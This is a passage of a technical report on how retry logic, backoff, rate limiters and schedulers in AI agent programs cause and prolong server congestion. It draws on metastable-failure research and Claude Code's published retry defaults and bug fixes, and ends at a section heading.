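# Retries, Rate Limits and Schedulers as Causes of Congestion Among Deployed AI Agents

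## What lies between a model's decision and a request to a server?

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it take actions such as searching the web, editing files, running commands and querying databases. Nearly everything an agent does sends requests to computers that other agents and people also use. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, so each round of its reasoning requires a request. Many of its actions send further requests to websites or to application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another's services. When a service receives more requests than it can handle, it responds more slowly, some requests fail, and in bad cases it stops working for everyone. Engineers call this overload, or congestion.

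Ordinary program code caused overload long before language models existed, by repeating failed requests, enforcing limits and starting jobs at set times. Agents run on the same kinds of code, and one view holds that this code causes their congestion much more than the model's choices do. Whether that is right depends on what each part of an agent does between the moment a model proposes an action and the moment a request arrives at a server.

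### From an instruction to the network

In the broad sense, a scaffold is the whole program around a language model, which sends the model's requests, runs its tools, and handles errors and timing. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a "harness" and treats "scaffold" as a near-synonym. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, distinguishes the two terms, defining scaffolding as the standing instructions and tool descriptions that the model receives, and the harness as the loop that calls the model and runs its tools. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) rejects that distinction on the ground that a running agent keeps reassembling its instructions and tools.

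Suppose a user asks a coding agent to diagnose and fix a failing test. The scaffold sends the model's provider a message containing the instruction, a list of available tools and some context. The model replies with text, which may ask for a tool that fetches the project's recent changes from the code-hosting site GitHub, but nothing happens on GitHub until the scaffold runs that tool. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design choices drawn mainly from one desktop agent program, describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". The scaffold checks whether its rules permit the call, asks the user for approval if the rules require it, runs the tool, and sends the result back to the model, which then proposes the next step.

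Joshi defines a step as one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow it. A turn runs from the message that starts the work until the scaffold returns control. Repairing a test can take many steps. A single coding session makes dozens of API calls, each dependent on the previous answer, according to *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a program for scheduling requests from several agents at once.

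The scaffold usually hands each request to a client library, ready-made code that opens a connection, sends the request and waits for the answer. Because a request that hangs ties up memory and connections, the client needs a timeout, the wait after which it treats a request as failed. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an essay on how Amazon runs its own services, recommends choosing an acceptable share of requests that time out though they would have succeeded, such as 0.1 percent, and setting the timeout at the response time that 99.9 percent of requests beat. With a much shorter timeout, clients abandon and repeat requests that were about to succeed. A timeout also doesn't show whether the server did the work, since it may have finished but answered too late.

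### How a service turns a request away

Before processing requests, many services pass them through a rate limiter, which is code that refuses or delays requests above a set rate. The two common designs treat bursts differently.

A token-bucket rate limiter holds at most *B* tokens and adds *r* per second. Each request removes one token, and a request fails if the bucket is empty. In any *T* seconds, the limiter therefore admits at most *B* + *rT* requests. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company's API uses this design, with capacity returning continuously rather than at fixed intervals. *Rate limits* also warns that the API may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second, so some requests in a short burst can be refused even if the client sends well under 60 that minute.

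A fixed-window limiter is simpler. It counts requests, admits up to *N* per period, and resets the count when the period ends. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* lists a usual allowance of 5,000 requests an hour for a logged-in user, and each response includes the time the window resets. Under a plain fixed window, a client can send *N* requests just before the reset and *N* more just after it. GitHub reduces such bursts with secondary limits, including a maximum of 100 simultaneous requests. Agents that share an account that has used up its allowance all receive the same reset time, so they may all retry at once.

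Every response in HTTP, the protocol of the web, includes a three-digit status code, which servers use to signal refusals. Codes from 400 to 499 indicate a problem with the request or its sender, and codes from 500 to 599 indicate a problem at the server. Three of these codes matter most for congestion.

*Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) introduced status 429, which means that the user has sent too many requests in a given time. The response may include a "Retry-After" header that tells the client how long to wait. *HTTP Semantics*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines status 503 as meaning that the server cannot currently handle the request because of temporary overload or scheduled maintenance. A 503 response may include the same header. Status 529 is not in either standard, but Anthropic's *Claude API errors* defines it as a temporary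 overload of the API. Software that does not recognize 529 can still handle it, since clients treat an unknown code as a generic error of its class, in this case a server error.

A 429 concerns the sender's own allowance, so slowing down usually resolves it. Slowing down does little about a 503 or 529, which concerns the state of the whole service. Servers don't always follow this distinction. GitHub may send a 403 where one would expect a 429, and Anthropic also sends a 429 to an organisation that has used up its monthly spending cap, in which case every retry fails until access resumes. An overloaded server may send no code at all. Nottingham and Fielding point out that answering each excess request uses resources, so dropping connections can be better. The client then receives only a broken connection or a timeout, which doesn't identify the cause.

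### Trying again

When a request fails or goes unanswered, code in the client library or the scaffold determines whether to retry it, that is, send it again. Retrying often works because many failures are brief or affect only some of a service's machines. But the Amazon Builders' Library essay calls retries "selfish" because the client takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. This does little harm when failures are rare, but much more when the server is failing because it is overloaded.

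The standard restraint is backoff, a wait before each retry that usually grows with every failure. In capped exponential backoff the wait before retry number *k* + 1 is

$$d_k = \min(d_{\max},\; d_0 \cdot 2^k), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

With exponential backoff that starts at one second and is capped at 30, a client waits 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds between attempts, then 30 seconds before each later one. Backoff alone makes retries less frequent but doesn't stop clients from retrying at the same time. If a thousand clients fail at the same instant and all follow this rule, they all retry one second later and, if those requests fail, again two seconds after that.

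Jitter is an offset, either random or fixed per client or task, that keeps clients from acting at the same moment. Agyemang and colleagues add a random amount between zero and *d*₀ to the doubled wait, then apply the cap. Because the cap comes last under their formula, the random amount has no effect once the doubled wait reaches the cap, and every client waits exactly the maximum.

Jitter is also useful for first attempts, because of schedulers. A scheduler is code that decides when a task or request starts. It may be a cron job, the traditional way to run something every hour or every night, or a queue that releases an agent's requests a few at a time. Joshi's system model includes schedules that start a turn with nobody present. For scheduled work, Amazon prefers a fixed offset for each machine, so that any resulting trouble recurs in a pattern an engineer can recognise.

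### Counting the requests

A simple identity ties these parts together:

**requests = tasks started × requests per task × attempts per request**

The left side is the total number of requests that reach a service, including repeats. Dividing it by time gives the offered load. The middle factor counts each distinct request once, no matter how many times code sends it. If the second and third factors are averages, the identity is true by definition and does not identify causes. It is useful because different parties control the three factors.

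Users and schedulers set the number of tasks. The model largely sets the number of requests per task, since it chooses whether to consult three sources or thirty, but the scaffold limits it. Joshi's program ends a turn after about 100 steps, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists stopping conditions and budget control among the things a harness has to handle. Tools also add requests, since a browser may fetch dozens of files to display one page the model asked for. Retry code sets the number of attempts per request, which includes only the repeats that code sends without consulting the model. If the model reads an error message and asks for the same thing again, that counts as a new request.

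If 1,000 tasks each make 50 requests and every request succeeds at once, the service receives 50,000 requests. If code may retry each request ten times, the service can receive up to 1,000 × 50 × 11 = 550,000, counting the first attempts. Ten is realistic, since Anthropic documents up to ten retries for most transient failures in Claude Code, its coding agent. The maximum is hard to reach because every request would have to fail ten times and succeed on the eleventh attempt. A request that fails on every attempt tends to end the turn, so the task's remaining requests are never sent.

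Intermediate cases are more informative. If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, and code allows ten retries, the average number of attempts is

$$a = \frac{1 - p^{11}}{1 - p}.$$

Retries add much more load as failures become more common. With 50 requests per task, the total is about 55,600 requests at a failure rate of one in ten, about 100,000 at one in two, and about 343,000 at nine in ten. The formula treats *p* as fixed, but in a real overload the extra attempts can raise *p*, and this feedback can prolong a brief overload.

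When several layers of code retry independently, the last factor is the product of their attempt counts. The Amazon essay describes a chain of five services, each making three tries, with a database at the end. When the database begins to fail, its load can grow by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. An agent can have retry code in at least two places, the client library and the scaffold. If the library made three attempts for each of eleven in the scaffold, the total would be 33 attempts.

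The timing of requests matters as well as their total, because a service fails at particular moments. The smallest allowance in Anthropic's published tables for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, is 4,000 requests a minute. At that rate, the 50,000 requests would take twelve and a half minutes, leaving aside the separate limits on the amount of text. But if a scheduler starts all 1,000 tasks at nine o'clock, 1,000 requests can arrive in the first second, compared with 67 at an even pace. Anthropic also has "ramp limits", which reject traffic that grows too fast even when it is below the ordinary limit, and advises customers to start scheduled jobs slowly. Amazon's engineers found that clients' periodic jobs bunched in the first seconds of a minute or just after midnight. They got clients to stagger those jobs, and the same work then needed less server capacity.

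In April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues ran eleven copies of Claude Code at once, on one API key and through one network proxy, and three of the copies failed partway through. They argue that the problem was coordination, not capacity, and that all eleven would have finished if they had started five seconds apart, but they are inferring this from a single incident. The fatal errors were two connection resets and a 502, which a gateway returns when it gets a bad response from the server behind it, so the shared proxy may have contributed as much as any rate limit.

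### Three meanings of "code is the real driver"

People who call code the real driver of agent congestion may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

One reading is that overloads usually start when a scheduler, a faulty loop or other code pushes the offered load above capacity, and seldom because of a model's choice. This is a claim about triggers, and researchers can test it by checking what happened first in actual incidents.

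Another possibility is that code determines how large an overload becomes and how long it lasts, whether the trigger is a model's choice, a rush of new users, a broken machine or anything else. The code does this by setting how many attempts each request gets after the first failures and when those attempts arrive. A test would hold the trigger constant and change the retry code.

The last claim, about research methods, is that single-decision games leave out what matters. In these games, each query to a model returns one move for the round, such as go or stay. The best-known example is the El Farol game, in which players each decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too full. Each player adds at most one visit per round. The basic game has no timeouts, retries or backlog (unserved requests that carry over to the next moment). According to this claim, results from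 such games are therefore weak evidence about congestion among deployed agents. Someone could accept that code sets the size of overloads and still reject this claim, because the games capture the choice that triggers an overload.

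## How do retries turn a brief overload into a lasting one?

The main way code can prolong an overload is through a feedback loop. Overload makes requests fail, clients send them again, and the repeated requests add to the overload. Engineers had seen this loop many times before anyone deployed AI agents, and they know fairly well when it dies out and when it keeps going.

### The thundering herd

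An overload can begin without any loop. The term "thundering herd" comes from operating systems, where several processes may sleep while waiting for the same event, such as an incoming network connection. If the system wakes them all when the connection arrives, one process takes it and the rest waste processor time waking up and going back to sleep. Linux now has ways to wake only one process.

Engineers also use the term for clients on many machines that act at once because the same event or clock triggered them. Charapko (2024), in slides for a conference of reliability engineers, describes a database that worked well until a daily timer in the client software went off on every active client at the same moment. Each client started a resource-intensive transaction, and the database stopped working.

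Without retries, a herd of simultaneous requests can pass quickly. If 1,000 requests reach an idle server that handles 300 a second, the server finishes them in under four seconds. The overload lasts only if something keeps adding work, which clients do when they time out before the server reaches their requests and then retry.

### How many attempts does one request cost?

Programmers add retries because they usually work. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* calculates that one retry raises the availability a client sees from 99 percent to 99.99 percent. At that failure rate, retries add about one extra request per hundred, but when every request fails, they double the load.

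The earlier formula for ten retries extends to any limit *r*. If attempts fail independently with probability *p*, the client always makes the first attempt, makes the second with probability *p*, and makes the third, which requires two failures, with probability *p*². Adding these up gives the average number of attempts:

$$a = 1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^r = \frac{1 - p^{r+1}}{1 - p}.$$

With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 10, the average is about 6.9 attempts per request, so the 50,000 requests in the earlier example became about 343,000.

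When several layers of code retry failed requests, as in Amazon's chain of five services, the product of their attempt counts is only the maximum number of attempts. Three layers of four attempts can turn one request into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, but only when almost every attempt fails. The bottom service receives attempts until one succeeds or all 64 are used, so if each fails with probability *p*, the average is (1 − *p*⁶⁴)/(1 − *p*). When half of all attempts fail, the average is 2.0, compared with 1.9 for one layer of four attempts. When 99 percent fail, it is 47, compared with 3.9 for one layer. Stacked retries can therefore go unnoticed in ordinary operation, and in any test with moderate failure rates, until nearly all attempts fail.

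### A retry storm in numbers

These averages hold *p* fixed, but in the standard example failures depend on the load. Suppose a server can handle 300 requests a second, and demand, meaning new requests without retries, is 280 a second. Each client times out after one second and retries a failed request once. The server works through its queue in order without checking whether the client is still waiting. On a normal day nothing times out, the offered load equals demand, and the server has capacity for 20 more requests a second.

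Now a fault halves the server's speed for ten seconds.

1. Requests arrive at 280 a second and leave at 150. After about 1.2 seconds, 150 are waiting, which is one second of work at the reduced speed.
2. Requests that arrive from then on wait longer than a second. Their clients time out and send a second copy, while the first copy stays in the queue. The offered load climbs to 560.
3. After ten seconds the fault ends and the server returns to full speed, but about 3,500 requests are waiting, nearly twelve seconds of work. New requests still time out, so the offered load stays at 560 and the queue grows by 260 every second.
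4. The server is fully busy with requests whose clients have stopped waiting. Its goodput, the rate at which it completes useful work, is close to zero.

This is a retry storm, and it does not end by itself. Without retries, the same fault would have left 1,300 requests in the queue, which the spare capacity of 20 requests a second would have cleared in 65 seconds. A one-second fault would have done no lasting harm even with retries, because the queue would have reached only 130 requests and none would have timed out.

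Because of retries, the server recovers only if demand falls far below the level it can normally handle. While every request times out, each new one gives the server two to process, so the queue shrinks only if demand is below 150 requests a second, half the server's capacity of 300. If an operator turns away 80 of the 280 requests a second, the offered load is still 400. Once the wait drops below one second, the retries stop and the server can handle the full 280 again. Discarding the queue also works, which is one reason operators restart overloaded servers.

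### Two states at the same demand

At a demand of 280 requests a second, this server can stay either healthy or overloaded, depending on its history. When healthy, it receives only those 280 requests and answers them all. When overloaded, it receives 560 a second and answers almost none in time. Below a demand of 150, only the healthy state lasts, and above 300, only the overloaded state does.

A metastable failure is an overload that a feedback loop sustains after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the framework, drawing on failures at Facebook. The paper calls a system vulnerable if it can handle its present load but a temporary overload could tip it into lasting failure. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since such problems were already well known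 in control engineering and operations research.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, turned the threshold of 150 into a general rule. If *C* is normal capacity, *w*ₗ the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and *w*꜀ the largest factor by which it can divide capacity, a system always recovers once the trigger has gone if its normal load is below

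$$C_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C}{w_L \, w_C}.$$

In the example, the guaranteed threshold is 300 / (2 × 1) = 150 requests a second. With Claude Code's ten retries, it would be 300 / 11, or about 27 requests a second, and if the code never stopped retrying, the threshold would be zero.

Few operators would run a server at a tenth of its capacity, and most don't need to. Above the threshold, failure still depends on how large the trigger is and how long it lasts. Huang and colleagues prove that the system recovers if the amplification built up during the trigger stays below the ratio of capacity to load. With a capacity of 300 and a demand of 280, that ratio is 1.07, so retries that add seven percent can put the server at risk. At a demand of 200, the ratio is 1.5, which gives engineers more time to remove the fault. Companies accept some vulnerability because spare capacity costs money every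 day and metastable failures are rare.

### How often do retries sustain real outages?

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for overloads that outlasted their triggers. They found 21 and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 failures at 11 organisations. Retries helped sustain 11 of the 21 public incidents. Most of the outages lasted hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over half the cases, engineers recovered by cutting the load.

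Their examples show that an overload's trigger may have little to do with what sustains it. In June 2014, a power loss started an outage of more than four hours in Amazon's SimpleDB database service. Retries sustained the outage, and a short timeout on the messages servers used to confirm that they were alive helped both to start and to prolong it. At Spotify in 2013, a load spike led to retries, and the software also wrote extra log entries for each request that timed out, so there were more requests and each took more work. One cluster of the Cassandra database had a severe load spike with heavy amplification but recovered when the spike ended. It had been running at 10 to 30 percent of capacity, consistent with the stability rule.

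About 45 percent of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations and software bugs, and about 35 percent of incidents involved load spikes. In the study, retries sustained overloads rather than triggering them. This is partly by definition, because the framework classes retries as a sustaining effect and the researchers searched for sustaining effects. We therefore can't tell from the study what share of all overloads retries prolong. The researchers also relied on reports that companies chose to publish, which often lacked detail, and used judgment to decide which incidents qualified. A less selective figure in the same paper is that metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade.

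Retries do not explain every lasting overload. In the Twitter incident, a load test on a busy day lengthened the queues in a core service. The longer queues filled its memory, so the software spent more time on garbage collection (finding and freeing unused memory), which slowed the work and lengthened the queues again. After the load test ended, the success rate stayed below target for many minutes until engineers restarted the service.

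### What formal models add

Unlike incident reports, models can show what would have happened with different retry code, because a researcher can rerun the same spike with one setting changed.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates one server that handles 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. Clients time out after nine seconds and retry up to three times. Arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds, then returned to 9.5. The queue filled to about 100 and was still full 600 seconds later. Without retries, a queue of 100 would drain in roughly 200 seconds at these rates.

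To explain the result, they described the server by two numbers, the requests in its queue and the failed requests waiting for a retry, and calculated when each tends to rise or fall. Both tend to fall when the queue is short, but both tend to rise when the queue exceeds about 65 requests and enough retries are pending. The classic model of a single queue without retries has no such threshold, because at any length the queue shrinks if requests arrive more slowly than they are served and grows if they arrive faster.

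Their formal definition captures the idea of two lasting conditions. Let *S* be the set of all states of the system and *D* a small subset, here one state with everything empty and one with everything full. The system is metastable with respect to *D* if

$$|S| \cdot \frac{\max_{x \in D} P(x \text{ reaches another state in } D \text{ before returning to } x)}{\min_{y \notin D} P(y \text{ reaches } D \text{ before returning to } y)} \le \rho \ll 1.$$

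The numerator is small when the system rarely crosses from empty to full or back. The denominator is large when the system soon reaches one or the other from anywhere in between. Under this definition a metastable failure isn't permanent, and the researchers prove that a full queue in their model eventually drains, though this can take a long time. For a model of two linked servers based on an industrial service, they calculated a characteristic time of 10⁷ seconds, about four months.

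The simulation also shows that the general threshold can be lower than recovery requires. With four attempts per request, the rule of Huang and colleagues guarantees recovery only below 2.5 requests a second, but the server recovered quickly when Alvaro and colleagues cut arrivals to 8 a second. The likely reason is the limit on the queue. A full queue of a hundred requests takes ten seconds to process, barely longer than the nine-second timeout, so many requests succeeded early and few used all four attempts. A longer queue or a shorter timeout would have required a deeper cut.

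In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) reproduce a retry storm in Nyx, a small programming language they built for such models. Their server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A component representing all the clients resends each unanswered request every four steps, without limit. The system recovers from a small surge, but after a larger one the number of unanswered requests grows without bound, even though demand has returned to 30 requests per step.

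A later paper disputes how Huang and colleagues classify metastable failures, which is by whether the trigger, and then the feedback, raises load or lowers capacity. It argues that the feedback in a retry storm does both, because retries add requests and the server then wastes capacity answering copies of requests it has already answered. The paper defines a metastable fault as a cycle in which each component's attempt to recover can disturb the next component. A metastable failure occurs when the order and timing of work let those disturbances outweigh the recovery. The paper also describes a failure at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers swung up and down indefinitely, rather than a steady overload, because a cluster manager kept putting overloaded servers to sleep before their replacements had woken up.

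The disagreement changes little about the arithmetic of retry storms, and Huang and colleagues already allowed both kinds of feedback to operate at once. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because if scheduling causes the failure, engineers may be able to prevent it without turning users away. In Nyx, the failure disappears if the server answers first attempts before retries. On the 300-request server, first attempts need only 280 of the 300 requests it can handle each second, so their queue shrinks no matter how many retries are waiting. But the server must be able to tell retries from first attempts. Goh (2018), in conference slides on protecting services from overload, suggests that clients label each request as one or the other. If a language model decides to repeat a request, however, the client would probably label it as a first attempt.

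### Backoff and jitter

Clients that fail together and rely on backoff alone keep retrying together, even if the provider accepts some of their requests. *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of 100 workers whose requests a provider refuses within the same 200 milliseconds. All of them wait one second, then retry within 200 milliseconds of each other. If the provider accepts 60 of these requests, the other 40 workers fail together again and all wait two seconds.

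Clients that fail at nearly the same time also retry at nearly the same time if they all wait equally long. Two workers that fail 50 milliseconds apart retry 50 milliseconds apart, whether the wait is one second or thirty. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) warns of these clusters and recommends jitter, which randomizes the wait. Without jitter, 40 workers that fail within a fifth of a second send all 40 retries within a fifth of a second. If each worker instead chooses a random wait between zero and two seconds, they send about 20 requests a second.

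Jitter changes only when retries arrive, and backoff often does no more than that. Brooker (2022) argues in *What is Backoff For?* that backoff helps with short overloads but helps with long ones only if it reduces the total work. Suppose every request to the 300-request server fails for one minute. The clients then have 16,800 requests to retry. Once it recovers, the server has room for only 20 extra requests a second, so it needs 14 minutes to absorb them. If backoff spreads the retries over less time than that, the offered load exceeds 300 requests a second again, even if jitter spaces them evenly.

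Whether backoff reduces the total depends on where new requests come from. If a website has a million visitors who each come once a day, making one visitor wait doesn't stop the next from arriving. But if a worker handles one job at a time, delaying its current request also delays all its later ones. In Brooker's simulation of a long overload, backoff had almost no effect on the amplification with a very large number of independent clients, but it worked very well with a limited number of one-at-a-time clients.

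An agent's coding session behaves like the worker if each request depends on the last answer, so its backoff lowers demand. A scheduler that starts a new session every minute, regardless of what happened to earlier ones, behaves like the stream of visitors. Brooker makes a similar point about programs that start a new thread for every call.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues seem to contradict him, since exponential backoff eliminates the retry storm in Nyx even though new requests keep arriving. Both results can be true if the single component that represents all clients lengthens its timeout for new requests as well as old ones. Real clients rarely share what they learn about a server, and each new client starts with the shortest wait.

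### Limits on retries

A retry budget limits retries in proportion to other traffic. Goh suggests, for example, capping them at 10 percent of a client's outgoing requests. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022), Brooker describes a version that depends on successful calls. Each one adds, say, a tenth of a token to a bucket of limited size, and each retry uses a whole token.

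In a collapse, the 300-request server would still receive 280 / 0.9, or about 311 requests a second, under the first rule, and its queue would keep growing slowly. Under Brooker's rule, no tokens arrive when nothing succeeds, so retries soon stop, the offered load returns to 280, and the queue drains. The drawback is that some requests fail that another attempt would have saved. The bucket also has to persist between requests. If a program starts a new process with a full bucket for every task, the tokens may never run out.

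Neither kind of budget helps when first attempts alone exceed capacity, but a circuit breaker does. It stops all calls to a service once errors pass a set threshold, then tries again later. If every client's breaker opened, the 3,500 waiting requests in the example would clear in 12 seconds. But a breaker also blocks calls that would have succeeded, such as when only some of a service's machines are down. And if the breakers all close at the same moment, the work that has piled up behind them can return as a thundering herd. The Amazon Builders' Library essay argues that breakers make a system switch between modes of behaviour that are difficult to test, and can add significant time to recovery. Amazon prefers token buckets, and built one into its standard client library in 2016.

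### Limits on all requests

Admission control, such as a rate limiter, refuses excess requests at the server before they join the queue. If the 300-request server refused any request that would wait more than a second, every request it accepted would still be useful when completed, and goodput would stay near 300 instead of falling to zero.

Refusing requests also uses capacity. Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, warns that a server can become overloaded while spending most of its processor time on rejections. Suppose a refusal uses a tenth as much capacity as an answer, and each of the 280 new requests a second leads to eleven attempts. The 3,080 refusals would use as much capacity as 308 answers, which is more than the server's total capacity. Google's remedy is for each client to compare the number of requests it attempted over the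 last two minutes with the number the server accepted. When the server has refused a large share, the client begins to fail some requests itself, without sending them.

Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* points out that limiting requests only at the entrance to a system may protect one component while moving the overload to another. For example, an agent's request to a website may pass the site's limiter and still overload a database behind it.

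Additive-increase/multiplicative-decrease control, or AIMD, lets each client search for a rate the server can bear. After a success the client raises its rate *x* a little, and after a sign of overload it cuts the rate by a large fraction:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \quad \text{(success)}, \qquad x \leftarrow \beta x \quad \text{(overload)}, \qquad \alpha > 0,\; 0 < \beta < 1.$$

If β = ½ and the rate includes retries, the first cut lowers the offered load in the example from 560 to 280, and the queue begins to shrink by 20 a second. A second cut lowers the load to 140, and the queue shrinks by 160 a second. The rule also tends to even out shares between clients that increase and cut together, because each cut halves the difference between two clients' rates and the increases leave it unchanged.

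AIMD doesn't reduce the amount of work users ask for. If they still ask for 280 things a second while clients send 140 requests, the rest wait on the clients' side unless someone cancels them. AIMD also works only if clients last long enough to adjust. Brooker attributes its success in TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, to having relatively few clients, which reduce the total work when they slow down. A thousand short agent tasks that each start at full speed and finish before the first refusal arrives would never reduce their request rate.

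## What do agent programs do when a request fails or a clock strikes?

The size of a retry storm depends on how many times clients retry, how long they wait before each retry, and how soon they give up on an attempt. The agent program's defaults determine these numbers unless a user changes them. Most of the evidence here comes from Claude Code, because Anthropic publishes its defaults in detail, along with many of the bugs it has fixed in them.

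### Which failures Claude Code retries

Claude Code's limit of ten retries applies mainly to failures early in the model's reply. The provider sends the reply piece by piece as the model writes it, and Claude Code allows fewer retries as more of it arrives. According to Anthropic, if a server error comes after the model has finished its reasoning but before it has started any text or tool call, Claude Code retries at most twice. Once the model has completed a tool call or a block of text, Claude Code doesn't repeat the request, because a second reply could run the same tool twice. It keeps what has arrived, runs any finished tool calls and continues from their results. Earlier versions discarded the partial reply after such a server error, so anyone who tried again had to request the same work again.

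Users can raise the limit from ten retries to 15. For sessions that run with nobody watching, such as automated tests, they can switch on a "retry watchdog" instead. Anthropic's *Environment variables* and the error documentation give these limits:

| Failure | Retries by default | Retries with the watchdog |
|---|---|---|
| Overload (529) or temporary rate limit (429) | up to 10 | no limit |
| Server error, or connection lost early in the reply | up to 10 | up to 300 |
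| No response at all before the deadline | 1 | up to 300 |
| Spending limit reached or credits used up | none | none |

The 300 retries take roughly three hours, or about 36 seconds each on average.

Unlimited retries may be less dangerous than they look under the stability rule of Huang and colleagues, which does not guarantee recovery at any load, however low, when retries are unlimited. A session that needs each answer before it can continue sends nothing new while it waits, and the watchdog's waits grow to as much as five minutes. At that spacing, a thousand waiting sessions with one pending request each would send about three requests a second in total.

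### How long it waits

Ten quick retries can be worse than unlimited slow ones. Anthropic's *Changelog* describes a bug, fixed on 8 April 2026, that made Claude Code use up all its retries in about 13 seconds when the server's Retry-After header asked for only a short wait. The program now treats its own backoff as a minimum. If *R* is the wait the server asks for and *d*ₖ is the backoff before retry *k* + 1, the wait is

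$$w_k = \max(R,\; d_k).$$

In the earlier example of backoff, where the wait starts at one second and stops growing at 30, ten retries take 181 seconds. A thousand sessions making eleven attempts each would send about 61 requests a second over that time, compared with about 850 if they finished in 13 seconds. The longer schedule would also give each session a better chance of success, since a one-minute overload would outlast all the attempts made in 13 seconds but not all those spread over 181.

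When Retry-After was long, sessions waited silently and seemed stuck, so a release on 7 April made Claude Code show the error immediately. The session then sends nothing until someone tries again. If the watchdog is on, the session instead waits for the limit to reset.

Claude Code's default timeout for a request is ten minutes, because a model can take minutes to write a long reply. In the example of the 300-request server, clients with a one-second timeout begin to retry when 300 requests are waiting, but with a ten-minute timeout, 180,000 would have to be waiting. Claude Code has shorter limits for a silent connection, and since April it has abandoned a stream after five minutes without data, but even at five minutes, 90,000 requests would have to be waiting. When a model provider is overloaded, most retries therefore probably follow explicit refusals, which come back quickly.

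If the API doesn't start responding to the first attempt in time, Claude Code gives the retry a longer deadline, just under ten minutes by default. Some company gateways hold a reply until the model has finished writing it, so a client with a short deadline would abandon the same work twice. Before a 2026 change, both attempts had the same deadline.

### Retries that cannot succeed

Waiting doesn't fix an expired certificate or an empty account, but a program that treats such failures as temporary can send eleven requests instead of one. Earlier versions of Claude Code made this mistake with certificate failures and some broken cloud credentials. They could also resend a request that was too long for the model until they ran out of retries. Until an update in the second half of 2026, the watchdog retried indefinitely after a session reached its spending limit.

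*Codex CLI Rate Limiting Behaviour* (2026), an April blog post, explains that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, receives an ordinary rate-limit error when ChatGPT subscribers use up their five-hour allowance. It retries up to its configured maximum, so the user can wait more than 30 seconds to learn that the allowance is gone. When an API key runs out of quota, Codex instead reports the problem and exits. Some older versions hung indefinitely when a workspace had no credits left.

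Status codes are part of the problem, since a 429 can mean "wait a second" or "wait until next month". Anthropic's API can now add a header that marks a 429 or 529 as not worth retrying, and recent versions of the watchdog generally don't retry when they receive it. Anthropic can therefore stop retries by programs on its customers' machines without waiting for the customers to change settings.

Programs can also retry too little. Claude Code used to end a subscriber's turn when it received certain temporary 429s unrelated to the subscriber's own allowance, although it retried the same errors for customers with API keys. Anthropic extended the retries to subscribers in mid-2026. Fewer turns now fail, but more clients retry when the service is short of capacity.

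### Retries on top of retries

The earlier example of 33 attempts assumed that the client library and the scaffold both retry. Anthropic's client library retries twice by default, but Claude Code reportedly turns this off and relies on its own retries. Developers who build an agent on the library need to do the same. If they leave the default on and put the call inside a loop of five tries, one request can become 15 attempts.

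Claude Code still has some layers of its own. If streaming fails, it may request the whole reply in one piece, and it can retry that fallback request too. On April 15, 2026, Anthropic capped these fallback retries because they were causing hangs of several minutes when the API was unreachable. It removed the cap the next day because "it traded long waits for more outright failures during API overload". Anthropic runs the API as well as the client, so it chose to keep the retries even though its own overloaded service has to handle the extra requests.

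A model can add another layer of retries. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks whether an action is safe before the scaffold runs it. Anthropic's *Error reference* explains that if the checking model is overloaded, the main model receives a message suggesting that it wait briefly and try again, and it usually does. The client library's retry limits don't cover these retries.

These defaults concern requests to the model's provider. If an agent runs a shell command that downloads files from a website, any retries come from the code in that command. Claude Code only limits how long the command may run. The limit is two minutes by default, and the model can raise it to as much as ten. The published retry settings are therefore little help in estimating the load that agents put on websites and other services.

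### The compaction loop

Code can also repeat requests when the service is working normally. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. As a long session approaches that limit, Claude Code "compacts" the conversation by asking the model for a summary and continuing from it. Compaction sometimes fails, for instance because the conversation is already too long to summarise.

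Until 14 March 2026, Claude Code could retry automatic compaction indefinitely after repeated failures. That day's release added a circuit breaker that stops the retries after three attempts. Each retry probably took a lot of compute, since a conversation that needs compaction is close to the largest the model can accept. The changelog entry confirms the fault but doesn't give the number of sessions affected or requests wasted.

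The compaction loop supports the view that code can create load without any choice by the model. But it may not have been a retry storm, because a conversation that is too long fails to compact even on an idle server. The loop could therefore add to an overload without depending on one.

Another bug, fixed three days later, came closer to a retry storm. Claude Code lets users attach scripts, called hooks, that run when the model is about to stop. A hook can block the stop and give the model a reason to continue. When an API error triggered such a hook, the hook's message led to another request, which could fail and trigger the hook again, so an overloaded API could have kept the loop going. By default, Claude Code now overrides a hook that blocks the stop eight times in a row.

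In April, Anthropic also fixed a bug in which tasks scheduled to run once ran repeatedly because the program skipped the step that deletes them.

### Work that starts by the clock

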